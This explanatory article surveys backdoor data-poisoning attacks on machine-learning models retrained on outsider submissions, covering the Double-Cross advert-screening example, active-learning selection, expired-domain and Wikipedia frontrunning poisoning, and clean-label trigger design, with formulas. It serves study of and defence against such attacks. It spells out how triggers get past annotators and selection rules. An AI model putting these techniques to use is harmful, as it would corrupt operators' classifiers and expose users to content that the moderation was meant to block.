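# Poisoning a retrained model by submitting data: backdoor attacks by outsiders on collection and retraining loops

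## Retraining on data from outsiders

Data poisoning means influencing a machine-learning model by controlling some of the data it trains on. Many companies keep training a deployed model on what the public sends in, such as uploaded adverts, suspicious files or chat messages, so a user can supply some of the training data through ordinary use of the service. If an attacker's examples look harmless but share a hidden pattern, the company may collect them, label them correctly and train on them. The model may then learn a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains the pattern.

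Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, note that people who build datasets often invite outsiders to contribute, whereas ordinary computer security tries to exclude them with firewalls, passwords and encryption. Some attackers leave corrupted material on the web for a harvesting program to collect. Others send it directly to whoever assembles the dataset, for instance through a chatbot or a spam filter. Direct submission matters most for a model in continuing use, because its operator keeps collecting new data.

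### Classifiers, labels and training updates

A classifier takes an input, say an image, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of categories, its labels. Take a classifier that screens adverts for a website and has two labels, *acceptable* and *forbidden*. (Real advertising policies have many more categories, but two are enough to show the mechanism.)

For each advert $x$ the classifier computes a confidence for every label. The confidences lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the output is the label with the highest one:

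$$\text{label}(x) = \arg\max_i \, \text{conf}_i(x)$$

An advert with confidences of 0.97 for *acceptable* and 0.03 for *forbidden* passes. An advert with 0.52 and 0.48 also passes, but only narrowly. The advertiser may see only that each advert passed, while the operator can see the confidences and use them to decide which adverts a person should review.

The confidences depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, which in an image classifier are typically millions of numbers. Training sets them. The training set consists of pairs $(x, y)$, where $y$ is the label that an annotator or some other process has given to $x$. A loss function scores each answer; a common choice is

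$$L = -\ln \text{conf}_y(x)$$

which is near zero when almost all the confidence sits on the given label and grows as that confidence falls. A training update then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and in practice the operator averages the loss over a batch of examples before each step. The update depends on the input and the label, but not on why the label is right. If a faint background texture happens to predict the label, an update can make the model rely more on that texture as well as on the visible content.

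### One turn of the loop

A retraining loop is a cycle in which a deployed model collects new data, has it labelled or rated, and trains further on it. For the advert classifier, one turn goes roughly like this:

1. Advertisers upload new adverts. On Google's platform every advert must go through review before the public can see it, according to *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (2024), so uploading an advert is enough to put it in front of the screening system.
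2. The operator selects some of the adverts for human labelling, since nobody can pay people to look at all of them. The choice may be random or may follow a rule.
3. Annotators compare each selected advert with written guidelines and mark it *acceptable* or *forbidden*.
4. The operator adds the newly labelled adverts to the training set and runs more training updates, either continuing from the current parameters or starting afresh.
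5. The new version of the classifier replaces the old one and screens the next uploads, some of which will feed the next turn.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the standard framework for moderating content as a chain from guidelines to human labels to training data to model. Operators refine the model repeatedly as feedback and new data come in, because the patterns it learned can change. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course page for engineers, gives the example of a model that predicts flower purchases from July and August data, works for several months, and then fails badly around Valentine's Day. In advert screening, some of the change is also deliberate. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, describe keeping policy classifiers up to date as a significant challenge because new threats emerge constantly.

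A deployed loop is more complicated than the five steps. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google classifier that judges whether a search query and an advert form an offensive pair. For example, an advert for a "Night Out Dress" is harmless until it appears beside a search for an eight-year-old's graduation dress. Human raters label a sample drawn both from adverts that users saw and from adverts that existing filters had rejected. A majority vote settles disagreements, and the operators keep labels only from raters who do well on clear-cut test cases. Because offensive pairs are rare, the team also searches for borderline ones, starting from known offensive adverts and following similarities between images and landing pages. An automated pipeline periodically retrains the model on fresh data.

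In that system, though, the raters' labels go to a large "teacher" model. The teacher then labels a far bigger set of examples, and the small "student" model that screens the traffic trains only on those labels, so human judgement affects it only indirectly. Kumar and colleagues report how well the system filters offensive pairs, but not whether a planted pattern would carry over from teacher to student. Their system is good evidence that companies run loops of this general kind, but not that a particular loop is easy to poison.

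Some moderation systems also handle new kinds of violation without retraining a classifier for each one, so an attacker's uploads have fewer chances to alter the classifier. Li and colleagues put relevant examples into a language model's input, and they report enforcing against new patterns within days. In *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads*, moderators describe a violation in words and the system compares images with the description.

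### Batches, streams and active learning

The simplest schedule is to retrain in periodic batches. The operator collects labelled items for a week or a month, trains on them together and releases a new version. The items are usually shuffled during training, so it matters little when an item arrived within that period.

Online learning, in the strict sense, means updating the model on each item as it arrives. Each update starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so the same items in a different order can produce a different model. An attacker therefore has to choose *when* to submit data as well as what to submit. Google uses "online training" more broadly, for any model that an operator retrains continuously or frequently, even in a nightly batch job.

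Active learning is a way of choosing which new items people should label. Mendez (2025), a Delft thesis, explains that labelling by hand is costly, so the operator picks a smaller number of the most relevant items. These are usually the ones with the least certain predictions from the current model, because labelling them is expected to improve it most. An operator can combine active learning with either timetable. The system may store all incoming items and send the most uncertain few hundred to annotators, or it may score each item on arrival and keep or drop it immediately. The second arrangement is called "stream-based" and is easy to confuse with online learning, but the kept items can still accumulate until a single batch retraining at the end.

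The rule for selecting which uploads to label greatly affects an attacker's chance of getting poisoned items into the training set. Random sampling gives every upload the same chance of being labelled. Under active learning, an uploader can improve that chance by sending items that confuse the current model. Mendez names backdoor attacks as a particular danger of active learning.

### Loops that take outside data

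Advert screening is one case among several.

- Spam filters train on email that outsiders wrote, and Goldblum and colleagues cite the open-source filter SpamBayes as an early system that researchers showed how to poison.
- Threat-intelligence platforms accept suspicious files from anyone, including attackers, and label them with anti-virus signatures or other external methods, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.
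- Data-labelling services such as Amazon SageMaker select incoming items by active learning and pass them to paid human workers.
- Chatbots can learn from what their users type, and Goldblum and colleagues point to the manipulation of the Tay chatbot as an illustration of the risk.

These loops differ in who assigns the label. The sender of a malware sample has no say over the anti-virus verdict, but a chat user may both write the message and rate the reply. Strangers can submit data to all of these loops. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) therefore lists poisoning during retraining as a separate attack from poisoning the original training set.

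### A backdoor in the advert screen

Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, use advert screening to explain how an outsider could exploit such a loop. The attacker wants to publish racist adverts, which the classifier blocks. He first uploads acceptable adverts, all with the same added pattern, which is too faint for a person to notice. The system selects some of them for labelling, and annotators correctly label them *acceptable* under the guidelines. When the classifier is next retrained, these images teach it to associate the pattern with that label. The attacker then uploads a racist advert with the pattern added, and the classifier passes it.

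The attack is called "Double-Cross" because it has to get past both the learning algorithm and the human annotators. The attacker never breaks into the company's servers or touches its stored data. The adverts are only an illustration, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ran their experiments on general image classifiers, attacking only their own models.

The *trigger* is the pattern shared by the poisoned examples and later added to inputs to activate the backdoor. NIST calls it a backdoor pattern and gives a square of white pixels as an example. The *target label* is the answer the attacker wants for inputs that carry the trigger, in this example *acceptable*. The *backdoor* is the retrained model's learned association of the trigger with the target label. Once the classifier has learned it, the attacker can put the same trigger on any number of forbidden adverts without poisoning the model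 again.

The usual measure of such an attack is its *success rate*, the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. The correct label for these inputs must be a different one, because otherwise a correct classification would count as a success for the attack. If an experimenter adds the trigger to 1,000 forbidden adverts and the retrained classifier passes 900 of them, the success rate is 90%. If the classifier passes 100 of the same adverts without the trigger, the trigger accounts for a net gain of 800.

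NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data, because the attacker must plant the trigger before training and present it again afterwards. This seems hard to do when the victim trains a model once on a private dataset. But when a platform retrains its advert filter on submitted adverts, an advertiser can do both through the same upload form, for example by submitting harmless adverts containing the trigger in March and a forbidden advert containing it in June.

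### Accuracy loss and adversarial examples

Much of the early work on poisoning had the cruder aim of making the model worse for everybody. NIST dates the first poisoning attack on spam classification to 2008, when the training data contained spam stuffed with long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block messages people wanted. Security researchers call this an availability attack, since users may have to stop relying on the system. Its weakness for the attacker is that the damage shows up in the accuracy figures that operators already monitor.

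A backdoored advert classifier can still classify ordinary adverts correctly. An operator who measures the new version's accuracy on held-out labelled adverts will not notice the backdoor, because none of those adverts contains the trigger.

An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that an attacker has modified so that a finished model gets it wrong. The attack involves no training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. For instance, the attacker might take a forbidden advert and search for a slight change to its pixels that makes the classifier label it *acceptable*. Xiong and colleagues use the older terms "causative" for attacks that influence training and "exploratory" for those that only manipulate inputs.

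Often, an adversarial change works for one image while a trigger works for all of them, but this difference can't be used to define them. NIST describes "universal" perturbations, which are small changes that cause misclassification when added to most images, without any poisoning.

An operator who has kept the model from before retraining can do a better test by running the same adverts through the old and new versions, with and without the suspect pattern. If poisoning has caused a general loss of accuracy, the new version makes more mistakes on adverts without the pattern. If the pattern is a universal adversarial perturbation, it gets forbidden adverts past the old version too. If there is a backdoor, both versions do about equally well on adverts without the pattern, but only the new one reliably passes forbidden adverts that carry it.

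The Double-Cross trigger is a slight exception, since its designers tune it to make the old model uncertain, so that active learning will select the adverts that carry it. But an uncertain model does not consistently classify those adverts as *acceptable*; it learns to do so through retraining.

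## What access the attack needs and what it does not

The attacker in the advert example uses only the upload form. Separating the kinds of access an attacker might have helps show how far an ordinary user can get with that form alone.

### Five powers

1. Reading what the victim has stored, such as the training set, the model's parameters or the training code.
2. Changing what the victim has stored, for example by editing a label or deleting an honest example.
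3. Submitting new items through a channel that is open to outsiders.
4. Querying the model, which means sending it an input and getting an answer back.
5. Presenting inputs to the finished model, so that its decisions on them take effect.

To read or change stored data, an attacker normally needs a *foothold*, which is any access inside the victim's systems, such as a compromised account or server. A *submit-only attacker* has no foothold but can submit items and later present inputs, and in many services can also query the model.

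Querying and presenting often go through the same web form, but an attacker may be able to do only one of them. A spammer presents mail to a company's filter without finding out whether it reached anybody's inbox. A public demonstration page lets anyone query a classifier, but it doesn't publish the adverts it labels *acceptable*.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker learns from each query. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues assume in both versions of the Double-Cross attack that the attacker knows neither the model's architecture nor its parameters. In the grey-box version, he sees the model's confidence scores for each query and knows the rule the loop uses to select items for labelling. In the black-box version, he sees only the final label and doesn't know the rule.

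### Six conditions for an attack by submission

Submission is enough if all of the following hold:

1. The loop admits the attacker's items.
2. It selects them for labelling.
3. They receive the label the attacker wants.
4. The model learns the trigger from them.
5. The model has not forgotten the trigger by the time the attacker uses it.
6. The attacker can present an input that carries the trigger.

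The first three apply to each item separately, so the attacker can make up for losses by sending more. Suppose he submits $n$ adverts, the loop admits a share $a$ of them and selects a share $s$ of those, and annotators give a share $r$ of the selected ones the wanted label. The number that reach training as he intended is

$$n \cdot a \cdot s \cdot r$$

With made-up figures of 2,000 adverts and shares of 90%, 20% and 95%, the product is 342. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues rely on this when they design their trigger. They accept that the selection rule will drop some images, because the attacker can submit more. They are stricter about images in which a person might see the trigger, since a single one could alarm an annotator.

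With a foothold, the attacker could insert a record straight into the training database. Without one, he relies on the collection system to store what he uploads, as it was designed to do. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the demand for ever more training data forces practitioners to automate and outsource its curation. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, considers models that train on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. He argues that unlabelled data is only useful if people spend less effort reviewing it, which makes it easier to poison. The attacker can learn what gets in without reading the database, because the service publishes its upload rules and he can see whether it accepts his own adverts.

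An outsider has no access to the labelling queue, so he can't move an item to the front, but under active learning he can raise its priority by making it confuse the current model. He can estimate the model's uncertainty from queries instead of reading it directly. If the service returns confidences, he can calculate the same uncertainty score that the loop will use. If it returns only labels, a wrong answer is a rough sign that the model is unsure. This can take many queries. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues allowed up to about 520,000 to train the program that produces their triggers. A real service might notice or refuse that many. Refusing them would deprive the attacker of information, but he could still submit items.

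An attacker who can only submit adverts does not need to edit labels. If he could, he would add the trigger to a forbidden advert and mark it *acceptable*. Instead, he adds the trigger to adverts that really are acceptable, and the annotators label them. He only needs to know the advertising policy or be able to recognise an obviously harmless advert. More careful annotators help him if they don't notice the trigger, because they are less likely to mislabel his harmless adverts.

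An attacker who submits data needs no access to the model's parameters or training code, because the victim trains the model on the poisoned examples along with the rest. With such access, the attacker could build in the backdoor directly. To tailor the examples to the victim's model, the attacker can use a substitute model that behaves somewhat like it. *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls* (2018) describes building such a classifier from a limited number of queries and using it to choose erroneous training data for the victim's next retraining. That attack aimed to make the retrained classifier less reliable, not to plant a backdoor.

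Poisoned examples that an attacker designs on a stand-in model can work on the target even if the stand-in isn't an exact copy. According to research that NIST summarises, this depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the stand-in is. NIST also cites work showing that extracting an exact copy of a model through queries is impossible, and that reconstructing one with equivalent behaviour is computationally prohibitive in general. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that earlier clean-label attacks needed a stand-in because the attacker had to contribute examples before the victim's model existed. In a retraining loop, the attacker can instead query a version of the model that is already running.

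An intruder could restore deleted examples at any time, but for an attacker who can only submit data, the operator decides how long they are kept. If the operator adds new items to a growing training set, later training runs will reuse the poisoned ones. If the operator discards items after one pass, the attacker can submit more with the same trigger in the next round. He can't inspect the new version of the model, but he can send it a triggered input and observe the output.

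**Presentation.** The attacker must be able to submit an input containing the trigger to the retrained model. A platform that screens public uploads usually allows this because it has to accept inputs from the public. But a photo service might train a model on its customers' pictures and use it only to sort an internal archive of older ones. A customer who planted a backdoor in that model might never get to use it. The service might also resize or compress uploads in a way that destroys the trigger, or close the attacker's account.

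None of the six conditions requires the attacker to read or change anything in the victim's storage. An outsider could therefore carry out the attack in principle, but how often all six conditions hold in a real loop has to be measured. Double-Cross tested retraining on the researchers' own models in an emulated loop, and separately tested selection and human labelling on a commercial platform.

### Access in four kinds of attack

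Researchers have studied many poisoning attacks that assume the attacker has much more access, so their results may not apply to outsiders. The clearest contrast with Double-Cross is the trojaned model, where the attacker is the supplier. A company outsources a model's training, or downloads a model someone else trained, and the supplier has built a backdoor into it. The supplier controls the data, the labels and the training process, so there is no annotator to get past.

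Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, study online learning. Their attacker knows the whole stream of examples in advance, including its order, and also knows the training algorithm, its settings and any defences. He may rewrite a limited number of examples, labels included. If $S_{\text{train}}$ is the original stream and $S$ the poisoned one, the restriction is

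$$|S \setminus S_{\text{train}}| \le K$$

which means that the two may differ in at most $K$ positions. In the experiments the attacker tries to raise the classifier's error rate in general.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, drop the assumption that the attacker can see the future. At each step he sees the item $z_t$ that is about to arrive and may replace it with another item $a_t$. The victim then updates its model:

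$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$$

In Zhang and colleagues' paper, the attacker knows the initial model $\theta_0$, the update rule $f$ and all the data so far, so he can work out the current model at every step. One of the paper's two attack methods doesn't need the formula for $f$, and Zhang and colleagues say it therefore applies to a black-box setting. But the attacker still has to see the model, because this method uses the current model $\theta_t$ and the arriving item to choose each replacement.

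| Attack | Reads stored data or model | Changes data or model | Submits own items | Queries the model | Presents inputs later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced or trojaned model | Yes, everything | Yes, full control of training | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |
| Double-Cross | No | No | Yes | Yes, for confidences or labels | Yes |
| Wang and Chaudhuri | Yes: the entire stream, the algorithm and the defences | Yes, up to $K$ examples | No | Not needed | Not needed to raise the general error rate |
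| Zhang and colleagues | Yes: past data, the arriving item and the current model | Yes, replaces the arriving item | No | Not needed | Only for goals such as a backdoor |

The claim that an attacker needs "no read or write access" is true of Double-Cross, but not of the attacks by Wang and Chaudhuri or by Zhang and colleagues, at least as published.

Wang and Chaudhuri justify assuming so much by arguing that security should not depend on keeping the system's design secret, and that attackers can often reverse-engineer a model's parameters. NIST similarly defends studying all-knowing attackers as a way to test a system against the worst case. This is sensible for evaluating a defence, since a defence that survives such an attacker should also survive one who knows less. But an all-knowing attacker's success is weak evidence that an advertiser could succeed.

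The assumption about write access is easier to relax than the one about read access. Suppose a stream contains 10,000 items, 10 of which the attacker submitted. He decides what those 10 contain, just as if he had permission to rewrite 10 positions in the stream. But he doesn't know the other 9,990 items, and he can't put his own wherever he likes. If other people do the labelling, he doesn't control his items' labels either. An attack that needs precise knowledge of the model at each step may be much weaker under these limits.

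### Wiki pages and expired domains

Some attackers leave material on the web for a crawler to collect, rather than sending it to the victim. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out two ways to do this to public datasets that many organisations use for training.

The first attack works on datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 408 million image addresses with captions. Its maintainers don't distribute the images, so users have to download them from the original websites. If the domain registration of one of those websites has lapsed, anyone can buy the domain and serve a different picture from the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who built the dataset and the people who download it see different content. They calculate that at 2023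 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for a year. New datasets are also exposed, because domains can expire while the data is being collected. Collecting the images for COYO-700M took nearly a year, and on the day the dataset came out in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of them for less than $1,000.

This matters only if people still download the images. To find out whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with a notice that the image was missing. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests there were for that dataset. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

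The attacker cannot edit the captions, which are fixed in the published list, but he can read them and buy domains whose captions already mention the category he wants. The labelling condition then holds because the caption came with the original image and nobody checks it against the new one. This isn't clean-label poisoning, because an honest annotator who saw the new image would often reject the caption.

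Carlini and colleagues also tested the effect by training their own model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their local copy. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time, and a second version made a content filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. These attacks target particular images and don't use a trigger, so they don't test a backdoor, but they are good evidence that a stranger can get influential data into a training set.

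The second method, frontrunning, is about timing. Many language models train on Wikipedia, and their developers normally use the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals, because its rules forbid crawling the live site. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. But the snapshot process goes through the articles in a documented order, and an attacker can predict roughly when it will reach a given one. If it reaches article $i$ at time $t_i$ and editors take a time $\Delta$ to undo the change, the edit has to happen at some time $\hat{t}_i$ with

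$$t_i - \Delta \le \hat{t}_i \le t_i$$

If $\Delta$ is five minutes, the attacker has a five-minute window. The snapshot keeps his text even after editors remove it from the live page.

The Wikipedia editor is a submit-only attacker. He uses the same edit button as everyone else, and his text reaches model developers through the published snapshot. The domain buyer is harder to classify because he replaces an item that the dataset's maintainers have already accepted. He controls a website that the victim trusts, but his purchase doesn't give him a foothold in the victim's systems, since he can't add addresses to the list and gains no access to the maintainers' or the downloader's storage.

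In both cases the attacker knows which addresses or articles the dataset contains without having to read it, because the maintainers publish that information. A company that crawls the web for its own private training set publishes no such list, so an attacker would have to guess which pages it visits.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose and found none. In one dataset of about three million images, only one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and it belonged to a reseller who answered every request with an advert. They found no suspicious domain in LAION-400M either, though they inspected only a sample of a few thousand. Six of the datasets have since adopted integrity checks for downloaded files, so the 2023 prices do not show what an attacker could do to those datasets today.

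### Annotators, customers and federated learning

A paid annotator sees the items in his queue and decides their labels. This small amount of legitimate write access makes him an insider rather than a submit-only attacker. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat the annotators as trustworthy throughout. An annotator working with an advertiser could mark a triggered, forbidden advert as *acceptable*, and they would no longer need harmless-looking examples. A majority vote among several annotators would make this harder.

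A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads a file of examples, and the provider trains a model further on them. The customer usually writes the desired answers as well as the inputs, which gives him far more control than an advertiser has. NIST counts access to a public fine-tuning service as control over the model. If only the customer uses the tuned model, he has not poisoned anyone else's model, though he may have removed the safety restrictions from his own. If he offers it to other people, he is like the supplier of a trojaned model. He resembles a submit-only attacker only if the provider also trains a shared model on his file, and in that case he also chooses the labels.

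In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own devices and send the resulting parameter updates to a central server, which combines them. A participant who can alter his update directly can send one that honest training on his data would not have produced. For instance, if the server averages 100 updates without checking their size, he can multiply his own by 100 to cancel the dilution. NIST classes direct tampering with updates as model poisoning. A participant who runs the official software unaltered and controls only the data on his device has access much closer to the advertiser's, although he also receives a copy of the shared model and can study it.

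NIST also describes a case from industrial plants, where software that detects attacks is often retrained on sensor readings from normal operation. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the plant collects those readings can train the detector to miss a real attack later. This may not require access to the training system, but it could require breaking into the plant's network to send the signals.

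### Submission as a form of writing

One could object that the distinction between submitting and writing is artificial. The attacker wants a certain example in the victim's training set, and after his upload it is there. How it got there hardly affects the model.

"No write access" is a poor description if it suggests that the attacker has no influence over stored data, because his submissions can end up in the training set. But with write access, he could add a racist advert labelled *acceptable*, change the labels on other people's adverts or delete the examples that contradict his. By submitting, he can only propose an addition, and the victim decides whether to keep it, whether to label it and what the label is. Unlike an intruder with write access, he therefore needs correctly labelled examples and has to worry about whether they will be selected.

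The attacker needs no access beyond what the service gives to ordinary users. Better passwords and stricter database permissions can keep an intruder out, but they don't stop an advertiser from submitting poisoned data through an account that works as intended.

An attacker can also learn about the model by querying it, since every answer reveals a little. The attacker sees only what the service returns, and the operator can reveal less by hiding confidence scores or limiting the number of queries.

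### How NIST divides the same ground

NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems such as classifiers and four for attacks on generative ones such as chatbots. These capabilities overlap with the five powers but don't match them one to one.

| Power | NIST, predictive systems | NIST, generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reading stored data or the model | Treated as attacker knowledge | Treated as attacker knowledge |
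| Changing stored data, code or the model | Training data control, source code control, model control | Training data control, model control |
| Submitting new items | Training data control, with a "label limit" if others assign the labels | Training data control |
| Querying the model | Query access | Query access |
| Presenting inputs to the finished model | Testing data control | Query access or resource control |

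The main difference is in training data control, which NIST defines as inserting *or* modifying training samples, so it puts an advertiser and a database intruder in the same category. NIST does separate attackers who control the labels from those who don't, using a "label limit" that it lists as a capability, though it is really a restriction on one. This distinction covers much of what makes Double-Cross difficult, but not whether the attacker can delete or alter other people's examples.

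*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions. It describes an attacker by a set of flags, which record, among other things, whether he can see the model, interfere with learning, or interfere with inputs during use. A submit-only attacker could not see the model but would have the other two abilities. The flag for learning covers any modification of the training data, so it too does not distinguish an attacker who broke in from one who used an upload form.

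Authors use the terms "grey-box" and "black-box" differently. NIST classes attacks that use a model's confidence scores as black-box, because the attacker still sees nothing of the model's interior. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the same access to the model grey-box, but their grey-box attacker also knows the selection rule, which an ordinary user wouldn't know.

Resource control, which NIST lists only for generative systems, means changing a document or web page that a model reads while it is answering. A single edit to a wiki page can count as both resource control and training data poisoning. If a chatbot looks up the page to answer questions, the edit affects its answers only until another editor reverts it, but if a developer has already collected the edited page for training, the edit can still affect the model after the revert.

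## How a correctly labelled example can teach a wrong rule

An outsider who cannot edit labels must use *clean-label poisoning*, in which every poisoned example carries the label that an honest annotator gave it, as the advertiser's harmless adverts do. In the older *dirty-label* method, the attacker also changes labels, for instance by marking a forbidden advert that contains the trigger as *acceptable*.

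Anyone who compares an item with its label can easily recognise dirty-label poison. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the example of a tweet full of hate speech that is labelled as containing none. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that even a crude check finds such items. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it over a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned and mislabelled. They then sorted the images by loss, starting with those where the classifier had the least confidence in the given label. The top 300 contained about 20 of the poisoned images, many of them obviously mislabelled.

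### What the label leaves out

A model can learn the rule "adverts with this pattern are acceptable" from labels that are all correct. The rule is true of every example the attacker submits, and if no forbidden advert in the training set carries the pattern, it is true of the whole training set. It fails only on the forbidden adverts with the pattern that the attacker will upload later.

The model may also fail to learn the pattern, because if it already recognises a picture of a garden chair as acceptable, it can get the answer right from the chair alone. Turner and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images in each. They added a visible corner pattern to images of the target class without changing the labels. Even with 1,250 such images, a quarter of the class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one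 of the ten classes. When the images were mislabelled, about 75 were enough for the same trigger to work.

### A model with two features

A very small model shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the classifier receives only two numbers for each advert. The first, $c$, summarises the content and runs from $-1$ for plainly forbidden to $1$ for plainly acceptable. The second, $t$, is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. A logistic model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a confidence $p$ that the advert is acceptable:

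$$z = w_c\,c + w_t\,t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Before the attack $w_t = 0$, so the trigger makes no difference. Now the model trains on a triggered advert that annotators have marked *acceptable*, written as label 1. The loss is $-\ln p$, and its slope with respect to $z$ works out as $-(1-p)$. The training update for the trigger's weight is therefore

$$w_t \leftarrow w_t + \eta\,(1-p)\,t$$

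With $t = 1$, the update adds $\eta(1-p)$ to the weight, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p$ is the model's confidence in the right answer. That is $0.02\,\eta$ if the model was already 98% confident and $0.45\,\eta$, about 22 times as much, if it was 55% confident.

The content weight $w_c$ also increases, by $\eta(1-p)c$. If $w_c = 4$, the advert with $p = 0.98$ has $c \approx 0.97$, so the update raises both weights by nearly the same small amount. The advert with $p = 0.55$ has $c = 0.05$, so its update raises the trigger's weight 20 times as much as the content's. An example the model is uncertain about therefore causes a larger update, nearly all of it to the trigger's weight.

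To get a forbidden advert with $c = -0.9$ past this model, the attacker needs $w_t$ to exceed 3.6. With $\eta = 0.1$ and the content weight held fixed, that takes about 470 updates on the uncertain advert, or about 17,300 on the confident one. Honest adverts have $t = 0$, so they don't change the trigger's weight. Only a triggered advert labelled *forbidden* would lower it.

The formula also shows why dirty-label poison is strong. The forbidden advert with $c = -0.9$ starts at $p \approx 0.03$, so labelling it *acceptable* gives a push of $0.97\,\eta$. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran attacks of this kind on an ordinary logistic classifier. They stamped a white square on 5% of the training images and relabelled them. The attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 96.7% of the time on pictures of clothing.

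Among correctly labelled examples that the model also gets right, those it classifies with the lowest confidence teach the trigger best. Examples that it gets wrong would teach the trigger even better, but the attacker would have to find or make adverts that a person judges acceptable and the model classifies as forbidden.

A deep network learns its own features from the pixels, so the two-feature model is only a rough guide to it, but research on such networks is consistent with the model. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes earlier work that picks "hard" images to carry the trigger, such as those with a high loss or a large gradient. In the logistic model, both loss and gradient grow as $p$ falls. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with the images on which a classifier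 was most uncertain and altered them to increase that uncertainty. They reached success rates of up to 94% with poison at 0.5% to 1% of the incoming data. However, their attacker can read the model's parameters, and uncertain images are also more likely to be selected for labelling, so the result doesn't isolate how much more the classifier learns from each image.

### Making the content harder to learn

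An attacker who has no uncertain examples can manufacture some. Turner and colleagues took correctly labelled images of the target class and made them harder to classify, without changing what a person would call them. One of their methods uses an image generator to move, say, a picture of a frog part of the way towards a horse. The other, which worked better, searches for a small change to the pixels that raises the loss of a separate, already trained classifier as far as possible:

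$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x', y)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the new image $x'$ close to the original $x$. Changing an image within such a limit is the usual technique for making adversarial examples, applied here to training images instead of the inputs of a finished model. The attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the true label $y$.

With 75 altered images, 1.5% of the target class, the attack's success rate passed 50% for half of the ten classes. Turner and colleagues also checked the explanation by measuring the loss on the poisoned images throughout training. The loss was about as low as on clean images, or lower, when the trigger was present, but it stayed high without the trigger. The network had learned to classify these images mainly from the trigger, although its accuracy on ordinary test images was unaffected.

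Making images harder to classify doesn't always strengthen the attack. When the researchers added random noise, a small amount strengthened the attack but a large amount weakened it. They suggest that a very noisy picture contains little else the network could use to classify it, so the network needs to learn only a weak association between the trigger and the label, which fails later when the trigger appears on a clear picture of something else. The pixel search adds features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to follow the trigger even when other features point to a different class. The attacker needs the network to do the same when he puts the trigger on a plainly forbidden advert.

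The corner pattern was conspicuous, so Turner and colleagues made a fainter version. They also repeated it in all four corners, because many training pipelines flip and crop images at random, which can remove a pattern placed in only one corner. This version needed about 300 images. Whenever it reached a success rate of at least 20%, showing the finished model the pattern at full strength raised the rate to nearly 100%. An attacker may be able to do this in practice if nobody inspects the later inputs as carefully as the training data.

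In the main experiments, the attacker knows the network's design and training procedure and has similar data. In a further test, attackers with only approximate knowledge did worse, but their altered images still worked clearly better than unaltered ones.

### Triggers that are easier to learn

A later line of work leaves the content alone and chooses a better trigger. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, argue that earlier attacks needed so much poison because their triggers were arbitrary patterns with no relation to the target class. Their attacker has examples of the target class and some public images of roughly the right kind, but nothing from the victim's other classes. He trains a stand-in model $f$ on the public images, briefly trains it further on the target class, and searches for one small pattern $\delta$ that makes the stand-in more confident about every target-class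 example at once:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_{x} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

The resulting pattern works like a concentrated feature of the target class. If that class is "bird", the network responds to the pattern much as it does to whatever features birds have in common.

This only appears to conflict with the logistic example, where a pattern that raises $p$ makes the push smaller. The trigger's weight in that example begins at zero, whereas a Narcissus trigger probably begins with an advantage. A network trained on birds already picks up features like it, so the poisoned images only have to strengthen the connection.

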